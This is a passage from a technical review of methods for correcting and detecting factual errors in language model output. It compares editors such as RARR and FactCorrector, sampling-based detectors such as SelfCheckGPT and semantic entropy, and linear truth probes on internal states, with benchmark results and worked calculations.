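| Reasoning for yes/no questions | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% |

EFEC scores highest every time if only support is measured. On Natural Questions, its support score rose by 12.9 points, compared with 8.0 for RARR. It often achieved this by cutting the draft to one sentence. For example, one draft named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission and gave 2014 as the year the commission began and 2016 as the year it reported, though the report came out in 2015. RARR changed the year. EFEC kept only the statement that the commission began in 2014, which got a perfect support score but left out the judge and the report.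 An editor could also get a perfect support score by replacing the draft with any page it had found.

Also measuring whether an edit keeps the text's original intent exposes this trick, but neither score measures whether the text is true. For example, after its search found a MeTV page offering a television series, RARR changed a correct statement that the series had aired on NBC to say that it had aired on MeTV, which was better supported but false.

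Gao and colleagues ran one test that came closer to measuring accuracy, in which a model extracted short answers from the revised texts. RARR's edits improved accuracy on Natural Questions by roughly 5%. On the yes/no questions, accuracy fell slightly with every editor, by up to 2.6%. Misleading evidence and incomplete edits may explain some of that drop. For example, in a draft about whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, RARR corrected the number of fingers on each hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that one hand was enough.

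Regenerating the rest of the text after a correction might avoid such contradictions. *From Architecture to Output* tested this by inserting the correct fact and letting the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so fewer later errors don't show that the correction was right.

### Errors fixed, errors introduced and truths lost

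To judge a correction method, readers need to know how many errors it fixed, how many it introduced and how much true content it lost. Suppose a draft has *e* false claims and *t* true ones. If the corrector fixes a share *f* of the false claims and turns a share *b* of the true ones false, then

false claims afterwards = *e*(1 − *f*) + *t* · *b*.

Suppose 5 claims in 100 are false and a corrector fixes two thirds of them. It removes about 3.3 errors, but if it also makes 4% of the 95 true claims false, it adds 3.8. On a draft in which half the claims were false, the same corrector would remove about 33 errors and add 2. Results on error-filled test sets are therefore a poor guide to how a corrector will affect a good model's answers.

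Most studies leave out at least one of these counts. The list results for Chain-of-Verification give totals before and after, which can hide new errors behind removed ones. RARR's main scores measure whether evidence supports the revised text and whether the revision preserves the original intent. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) write in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* that evaluations "almost universally" treat the automatic checker's verdicts as true. If the checker flags a true claim, such an evaluation counts the claim as an error and its rewrite as a success. Huang's 2026 review also calls for separate counts of corrections and regressions.

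*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a corrector built by IBM researchers. The software splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence and uses all the supporting and contradicting evidence to estimate the probability that each claim is true. A language model then rewrites the doubtful claims. On a test set in which half the answers contained deliberate errors, the share of supported claims rose by 21 points on average. That figure deserves caution because the tool that scored the answers also selected the claims to rewrite.

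A human check of 30 answers is more informative. The corrector fixed 67.4% of the false claims but lost 27.7% of the true ones. Answers had an average of 2.3 false and 4.4 true claims, so the corrector fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 true claims per answer. A lost claim may have been dropped rather than made false, but the reader still loses correct information.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also ran correctors on 100 true claims whose evidence included contradictory documents, so the right response was to change nothing. As rated by a judge model, FactCorrector kept the meaning in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on the language model inside it. When models corrected the claims from their own knowledge, they kept the meaning in only 17% to 30%. On history answers that were already about 90% accurate, correcting from their own knowledge didn't raise the score for any of the four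 models and sharply lowered it for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Masimov and colleagues provide the fullest count. They built a checking system from OpenAI models and tested it on 160 cardiology questions. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that the checker rejected, up to three times. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four search set-ups, then examined all 606 of the checker's initial objections by hand. A practising doctor confirmed the real errors.

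Only 284 of the objections, or 47%, concerned real errors. In 235 cases the checker rejected a claim that agreed with the guidelines, and the rest involved other sources or other editions of a guideline. Many objections were repeats, so the next table counts each distinct claim once.

| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims rejected by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
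| Weakened or narrowed | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the objection | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The system fixed 38 errors and made 15 correct claims wrong. Of the claims the checker still rejected in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system cut errors roughly tenfold, leaving them in 1.7% of answers. But that percentage excludes false claims that the checker accepted. To estimate how many there were, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The result implies that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or some 450 across the experiment (plausible range 95 to 963). If 450 is right, the checker caught only about four in ten errors. The mistakes it missed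 in the sample were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, but a small numerical error can still change a treatment decision.

Repeating the check finds more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A stronger checker can also help locate errors. GPT-5.4 reviewed 300 accepted claims and flagged 11 as wrong. A doctor found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 drawn at random from the rest. The other eight flagged claims were correct, so it is better to have a doctor review flagged claims than to rewrite them automatically.

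## Can false statements be detected from a model's outputs?

Software can detect some false statements from a model's outputs alone. When a model lacks a fact, it often gives different answers on different runs, assigns low probabilities to the words it produces, or reports low confidence when asked. A detector can use any of these signs, but they all work much less well on mistakes that the model makes every time.

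### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are the easiest signal to get, because the model already computes them when it generates an answer. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use two unfinished sentences to explain how these probabilities can indicate errors. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" should get a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the one the model picks is probably wrong.

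A detector can score a sentence by the average of −ln *p* over its tokens or by the highest value. Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3, and the last is a date. The average is 0.35 and the maximum is 1.20. The three high-probability tokens pull down the average, so the uncertain date is easier to detect from the maximum. Many papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average and therefore ranks answers in the same order as the average.

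These measures mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. If "Lind", "Dr Lind" and "It's Lind" each have a probability of about 0.3, every answer looks doubtful, even though the model names the same person about nine times in ten.

### Confidence stated in words

A system can also ask the model to rate its confidence. The simplest way is to request a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. In another method, P(True), the system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. P(True) requires access to token probabilities, but its score depends less on how the answer is worded because the question is about the claim.

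A score can rank answers well and still be a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested P(True) and stated confidence with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA questions. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for stated confidence. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 53 percentage points for P(True) and 20 for stated confidence. P(True) was therefore better for choosing which answers to check, but its values would badly mislead a user who read them as percentages.

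*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence. Developers can train a model to state better-calibrated confidence by penalising the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is then 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors across 17 datasets. A model's stated confidence was a weak signal of whether its statements were false. On question answering, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.68 for four Llama and Qwen models. On summaries, it was between 0.51 and 0.56, close to guessing.

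### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT measures disagreement between samples. The model writes a main response at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, and the software compares each sentence of the main response with every sample. In the most accurate variant, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. For example, if the answers for "Ruiz has directed the observatory since 2015" are "no" for 14 samples and "yes" for the other six, the score is 0.7.

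Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers reported the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUROC, so guessing would score 73.0, the percentage of false sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 and average token probability scored 83.2. Token probabilities from another model, LLaMA 30B, scored only 75.4, so they are a poor substitute when a company doesn't reveal its own model's probabilities.

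Some of those errors were easy to catch because GPT-3 had invented whole passages. When the researchers excluded these passages and looked only for major errors, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, against 29.7 for guessing. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised that score to 65.3 but barely changed the main result. Outside evidence therefore helped most with passages that mixed truth and error.

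### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents a three-step algorithm that measures the disagreement between answers as a single number.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" form one group. A language model makes these judgments.
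3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group and compute the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

The standard version estimates *p* from token probabilities. A discrete version uses each group's share of the answers instead, so it needs only the model's output text. It performed about as well as the standard version.

Suppose ten answers to the observatory question name Ruiz five times, Lind three times and Okafor twice. Then

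*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different names would give ln 10, or 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

The result depends on whether the software groups answers sensibly. In one example, LLaMA 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The software put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

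Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect errors that vary arbitrarily between samples. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The researchers explicitly excluded consistent errors learned from bad training data, such as common misconceptions, as well as systematic reasoning failures and lies in pursuit of a reward.

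They called the errors they targeted "confabulations". Kim and colleagues use the same word for persistent errors, which no tested rewording corrects. The two categories can overlap. For example, a model that never learned someone's birthday may invent a different date each time it is asked. Semantic entropy can detect this error, even though no wording of the question would produce the right date.

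The original experiments used LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five question datasets, with one-sentence answers and no supporting passages. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which counts every phrasing as a different answer.

### When every sample repeats the error

The main objection to all such methods is that a model may repeat a common misconception every time, so agreement between samples, as Huang puts it, "supplies no independent witness". If a model answers ten times that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the entropy of its answers is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Taking a hundred samples would probably not help.

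Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors separately on consistent and varying errors. They drew 15 further samples for each wrong answer and called the error consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUROC values across four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which contains science questions.

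| Detector | Varying errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail on the consistent errors, because the researchers selected them for agreement across 15 samples. If computed on those same samples, the discrete version would give every one of these errors an entropy of 0. No correct answer can score lower, so the AUROC could not exceed 0.5. The declines for the other two detectors are more informative, since neither compares samples. P(True) held up best, but for one model it was close to chance on SciQ.

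Consistent errors may also become a larger share of the total as models improve. In Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Those models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

A different model can provide a more independent check. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) computes entropy over answers from several models. Using other models should help least with misconceptions widespread on the web, because most models will have trained on them.

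### Results on newer models

Later studies confirm that semantic entropy can detect errors but disagree about how well. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, obtained AUROC values on TriviaQA at least as high as the original average for three of four models. Li and colleagues obtained much lower values on a broader mix of up to eight question-answering datasets. In the table, a dash marks a combination the study did not report.

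| Study | Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Token probability | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| Phillips and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.84 | – | – | – |
| Phillips and colleagues | Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| Phillips and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | – | – | – |
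| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Mixed | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mixed | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 in one study and 0.66 in another. Li and colleagues drew only five samples per question and included multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions. The studies also graded answers differently, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

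Token probability and P(True) beat semantic entropy in every row that compares them, although both need only the original answer and at most one more question. Farquhar and colleagues noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive for very capable models. The newer results are consistent with that, but they don't establish a single best detector.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, found that the ranking of detectors depends on the model. They tested SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of checking whether they imply each other. On TriviaQA with the small gemma-2-2b, SINdex scored 0.80, perplexity 0.74 and a version of P(True) 0.70. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the version of P(True) scored highest, at 0.81, while SINdex scored 0.68 and perplexity 0.55. An operator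 should therefore test detectors on the model and the kind of questions the detectors will face.

False answers are even harder to detect in mathematics when the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, Ou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.51 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for P(True).

### Reducing the cost

Semantic entropy requires generating extra answers and comparing them. The software checks each new answer against one member of every existing group, in both directions. Ten answers take 18 checks if they are all identical and 90 if they are all different. SINdex replaces these checks with similarity calculations that take less computation, but it still needs the ten answers.

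Drawing fewer samples also saves money. Manakul and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages correlated with human ratings almost as well when it used four samples (0.76) as when it used 20 (0.78). Their cheapest variant, which looks for words that seldom occur in the samples, scored 85.6 on the main sentence test, still better than average token probability did. Other methods try to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states without drawing extra samples.

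Li and colleagues measured running time as well as accuracy. Generating several answers always took longer, but on question answering, methods that used a single answer often did about as well. The extra answers were more worthwhile for reasoning and programming.

### Long answers

Sampling is harder to apply to a biography than to a trivia question. If the software regenerates the biography's second sentence ten times, some versions may describe the person's family and others their career, so the versions can differ in meaning even if they are all true.

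Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answered each question three times, and the software computed the entropy over those answers plus the original claim, then averaged the results across the claim's questions to score it. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method worked better overall than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A version of P(True) did slightly better than the entropy method once the system had rejected the 20% of claims that looked most doubtful.

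*SeSE* (2025) points out that this procedure adds assumptions and requires more computation as the number of samples grows. For 30 claims with two questions each, the model would have to write 180 extra answers. A badly written question can also have several correct answers, and the variation among them looks like uncertainty.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler procedure that reuses 25 complete responses to the same prompt. The software classifies each response as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and computes the entropy over these three categories. The entropy is therefore 0 whether all 25 responses support the claim or all 25 contradict it. SelfCheckGPT would give a claim that all 25 contradict the highest possible suspicion score, because it measures support for the claim instead of agreement among the responses.

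False statements are also difficult to detect in summaries, perhaps because two accurate summaries can include different facts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on summaries of news articles. A SelfCheckGPT variant that checks for contradictions did better, scoring between 0.59 and 0.70.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model may consider and reject several answers before it gives one, so a single response can already reflect some of its uncertainty. Further samples may add less information, and each takes a lot of compute because it includes another long chain of reasoning. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested how much further samples add, using gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 sets of mostly multiple-choice questions.

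They measured stated confidence, agreement (the share of samples that gave the most common answer), and a combined score that averages the two. If two samples both choose option B, with confidences of 90% and 70%, agreement is 1, average confidence is 0.8, and the combined score is 0.9. If the samples had chosen different options, agreement would be 0.5. The table gives each AUROC averaged over the three models.

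| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Using both signals with two samples worked better on average than using either signal alone with eight, which suggests that the signals catch partly different errors. But performance varied by subject. On law questions, stated confidence from one sample scored only 0.57, and combining both signals over eight samples raised this to 0.68.

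Multiple-choice questions also make agreement easy to measure, because the software only has to compare letters. But they include the right answer among the options, unlike a user's question about an obscure date. The results are therefore stronger evidence about reasoning than about recalling facts.

### From a detector score to a more truthful answer

An AUROC of 0.9 means that a detector usually ranks errors above correct answers, but the user still receives the same text unless the system acts on the score. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* measures detection by AUROC and mitigation separately, by the share of final answers that are correct.

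Farquhar and colleagues report that when a system uses semantic entropy to refuse the most uncertain questions, its accuracy on the remaining questions improves. They also suggest using high entropy to trigger a search.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that the answers with the lowest suspicion scores are reliable. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Entropy is zero for 600 of the answers, and 60 of those are wrong. Of the other 400, 240 are wrong. Even if entropy can't separate right from wrong within those 400, the AUROC is 0.79, the same as the average in the original experiments. But if the system gives only the zero-entropy answers, one in ten is still wrong, and a stricter threshold can't reduce that because entropy can't go below zero.

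Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA had zero or near-zero entropy, including both correct and wrong ones. They also found that, with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based methods could reduce the error rate to 15% only by withholding nearly every answer.

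## Can false statements be detected from a model's internal states?

Probes can separate true statements from false ones well when the statements resemble their training examples. They do much worse on new topics and on false statements about familiar subjects. Their main advantage is that they take little computation to run. A probe uses internal states that the model has already computed, so it needs no extra samples and can flag a doubtful word while the model is still writing.

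### How to build a truth probe

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false. They can be simple sentences about cities or animals, or a model's own answers to questions.
2. Run the model on each statement and record its internal state at one layer and one word position. Researchers often choose the last word, because attention can bring information there from the whole statement.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the recorded states.
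4. Test the classifier on new statements, preferably about new topics.

The classifier computes

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Here *h* is the recorded state, *w* is a weight vector of the same length, and *b* is a constant. If the label 1 means "false", *p* is the estimated probability that the statement is false. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the false examples and close to 0 for the true ones. For example, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5, a state of (1.2, 0.4) gives 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so *p* is 0.82. A state of (0.3, 0.9) gives −0.8, so *p* is 0.31.

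Detecting false statements from internal states works very well on easy material. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.96 for a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using short statements on topics such as cities and animals.

### The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy

Much of the early interest in probes came from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which tested them on LLaMA 7B, a model that is now several generations old. The researchers made 5,918 pairs by matching TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers. They then fitted a probe to each attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. They reported a gap of about 40 percentage points between probe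 accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers.

The result shows that LLaMA's states contained information about which answers were true, in a form simple enough for a linear classifier to use. It doesn't show that the model "knew" the answers to 40% more questions than it got right, because judging a supplied answer is easier than producing one. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise it in a list.

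The researchers also made the test easier for the probes by splitting the data by question-answer pair instead of by question. Each question had about seven answers, so almost every question in the held-out part also appeared in the training part with other answers. After training on one false answer about knuckles and arthritis, a probe could reject another because of its similar wording. The probes were also trained on labeled answers, so their success doesn't show whether the model uses the same information when it writes.

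### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Some internal features indicate whether a model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + a constant.

For any given state, most of the amounts *a* are zero. A feature is active when its amount is above zero. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that, across all four types of entity, were active on many known entities and few unknown ones, or the reverse.

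The clearest features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

A model can recognise a name and still get a fact about it wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict errors. They examined the internal states of the chat version of Gemma 2B just before it answered questions, excluding those it refused. The best feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news text about undisclosed or unknown details, such as the cause of a fire, so it may represent missing information in general.

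### Training with few labels

Labelling answers is expensive, and true and false answers often overlap in a model's unaltered states. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with the Truthfulness Separator Vector. After the model answers a question, the software runs the question and answer through it again and adds a learned vector to the states at one layer. Training adjusts this vector until true and false answers form two clusters in the last layer. Training starts with as few as 32 labelled answers. The software then uses the clusters to guess labels for a larger pool of answers, adds the 128 most confident guesses to the training set and trains the vector again.

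The detector compares a new answer's final state *r*, scaled to length 1, with the centres of the two clusters. The score is equivalent to

*p*(true) = sigmoid(*κ*(*μ*ₜ − *μ*ᶠ) · *r*),

where *μ*ₜ and *μ*ᶠ are the centres for true and false answers and *κ* sets how sharply the score changes between them. This is still a linear probe, but one applied to altered states. The answer itself doesn't change, because the vector is absent while the model writes.

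On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached an AUROC of 0.84 with 32 labelled examples and 0.86 with the whole training set labelled. SAPLMA, a standard probe from 2023, scored 0.78 with all the labels. When Park and colleagues removed only the vector, their method's score fell to 0.52. A vector trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.80 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.84 for one trained on TriviaQA.

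A developer would need more than 32 labels, because the researchers used another 100 question-answer pairs for validation. They judged whether an answer was true by its similarity to a reference answer, though they report that the method still worked when GPT-4o was the judge.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

A probe can score every token as the model writes, which suits long answers that mix true and false statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had several open models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported, unsupported or having too little information, and the researchers counted the last label as unsupported.

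The probe applies the sigmoid formula to the state at each token and uses the highest token score as the score for the whole name or date. For example, the model may split the year in "born in 2002" into "20" and "02", with only "02" being wrong. If these tokens score 0.1 and 0.7, the date scores 0.7. Part of the training rule uses this maximum, so the probe does not have to flag every token of a wrong date.

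The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. The "adapted probe" is trained along with small sets of extra weights inside the model. The last column shows how many errors this probe caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe | Errors caught by adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
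| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH, worked problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes' training data had no medical or mathematical examples like those in HealthBench and MATH, so the results on these benchmarks are good evidence that the probes learned something more general than the style of LongFact answers. A linear probe leaves the model's text unchanged, while the extra weights can alter it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a training penalty kept that change very small while the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

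At the setting in the table, the adapted probe would still raise many false alarms on long answers. If an answer contained 40 names and dates, 4 of them invented, the probe would catch about 3 of the 4 and also flag 3 or 4 of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

The labels were also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a test with inserted errors, Claude found 81% of them but flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

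The method is also poorly suited to errors in which every name is real. In "Ruiz directs the observatory", for example, both Ruiz and the observatory exist, but Ruiz doesn't direct it. The annotations sometimes covered whole phrases in such cases, though the probes mainly target invented items.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026) used similar probes to trigger corrections. One probe found checkable claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model decided in a separate prompt whether to keep, retract or correct it. After further training in which other probes rewarded good corrections, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Without that training, using the probes and inserting corrections as the model wrote reduced them by roughly 31%, which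 is the more relevant figure for operators who can't retrain their model.

### What a probe may detect instead of falsehood

A high AUROC shows that a model's internal states differ between true and false statements, but the probe may be detecting something other than truth. For example, if most errors in the training set concern obscure athletes, a probe could succeed by detecting athletes. Huang recommends controls for wording, sentence form and causation. Testing on held-out topics checks whether the probe relies on topic, as in the athlete example.

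| Possible problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe detects a topic with many errors | Train on some topics and test on others |
| The probe detects sentence form, such as "not" | Use matched statements with reversed labels, such as "Lind directs it" and "Lind does not direct it" |
| The probe depends on exact wording | Reword the statement without changing the fact |
| The feature predicts errors but does not cause them | Change the state along that feature, and by the same amount in random directions |

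On some popular tests, a detector can score well by responding to an answer's wording rather than its truth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put the answer text in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple text comparison that didn't use the model's internal states reached an AUROC of 0.98. One of their own probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

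Haller and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann found that the original SAPLMA probes failed on negated versions of their own training statements. A probe that had learned to detect truth should have changed its verdict when adding "not" reversed a statement's meaning.

Haller and colleagues then tested whether the problem lay in the probes or in the models' states. They added typos, changed the word order, negated statements and translated them into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered text. AUROC still fell in all ten models as the text became less like ordinary training text. Since the new probes had seen the same kinds of alteration in training, the states must have separated true from false less clearly. AUROC also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in a standard test.

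Familiarity is another confounding factor. A model is more often wrong about obscure people, so a probe that detects obscurity will also predict many errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separating errors that rely on an association with the person from errors that don't. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" may be relying on a strong association between Obama and Chicago. If it gives a random city for someone it barely encountered in training, there is no such association. The study sorted the errors by blocking attention to the person's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3 8B.

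| Signal | Errors from strong associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views predicted the "other" errors almost as well as the probes did, without using the model at all. Much of the probes' success on those errors may therefore come from how well known the subject is. On errors from strong associations, the best probe did better than guessing, but not by enough to be reliable. These errors made up about 30% of all errors on the most popular subjects and about 1% on the least popular. Since people often ask about well-known subjects, a probe may miss many of the errors that ordinary users encounter.

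### Probes on new datasets

Park and colleagues found little loss in performance when they moved their detector from TruthfulQA to TriviaQA, but both datasets consist of short general-knowledge questions. Yao and colleagues tested a larger change by training probes on three sets of general questions and testing them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Across four models, SAPLMA scored between 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 when trained on BioASQ itself.

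Their own method reduces the influence of the topic by removing the part of the answer's state that points in the same direction as the question's state:

*v* = *h*ₐ − ((*h*ₐ · *h*_q) / |*h*_q|²) *h*_q,

where *h*ₐ is the state at the end of the answer and *h*_q the state at the end of the question. A probe on *v* scored between 0.72 and 0.78 on BioASQ after training only on general questions. For each of the four models, however, the sampling method SINdex scored slightly higher without any labels. A version of the probe that also included the question's state reached 0.90 to 0.92 on TriviaQA, far above SINdex, when the training and test questions came from the same set. An operator with labelled examples of the right kind should probably use a probe, while sampling may be safer for unfamiliar questions.

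Hussain and Kantarcioglu found even worse transfer between some datasets. A probe trained on HaluBench, which mixes questions from several fields, scored 0.80 on that set but 0.60 on TruthfulQA. A probe trained on medical answers scored 0.33 on HaluBench, so it usually ranked correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors. A cut-off chosen on one dataset could therefore remove mostly correct answers on another.

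The useful signals can differ between tasks. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a model's attention went to earlier text. This share was lower for false summaries of news articles than for accurate ones, but on HaluEval it didn't separate false answers from factual ones.

### Does the feature cause the error?

A feature can predict errors well without causing them. For example, the model's internal state might encode how obscure a subject is, but later layers might never use that information. To test for causation, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes.

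Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the "unknown entity" feature affects refusal, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost all of them, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. They also strengthened ten random features for comparison, because any large disturbance might make a model behave oddly. The results are good evidence that the feature affects refusal, at least in the 2B model. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

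Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, so the feature still isn't a truth detector. Its effect on refusal also doesn't show whether changing it can make answers more accurate.

### Who can use these monitors

Fitting a probe requires access to the model's internal states. Anyone who runs an open model has this access, and so does a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company's customers usually receive only text and perhaps some token probabilities.

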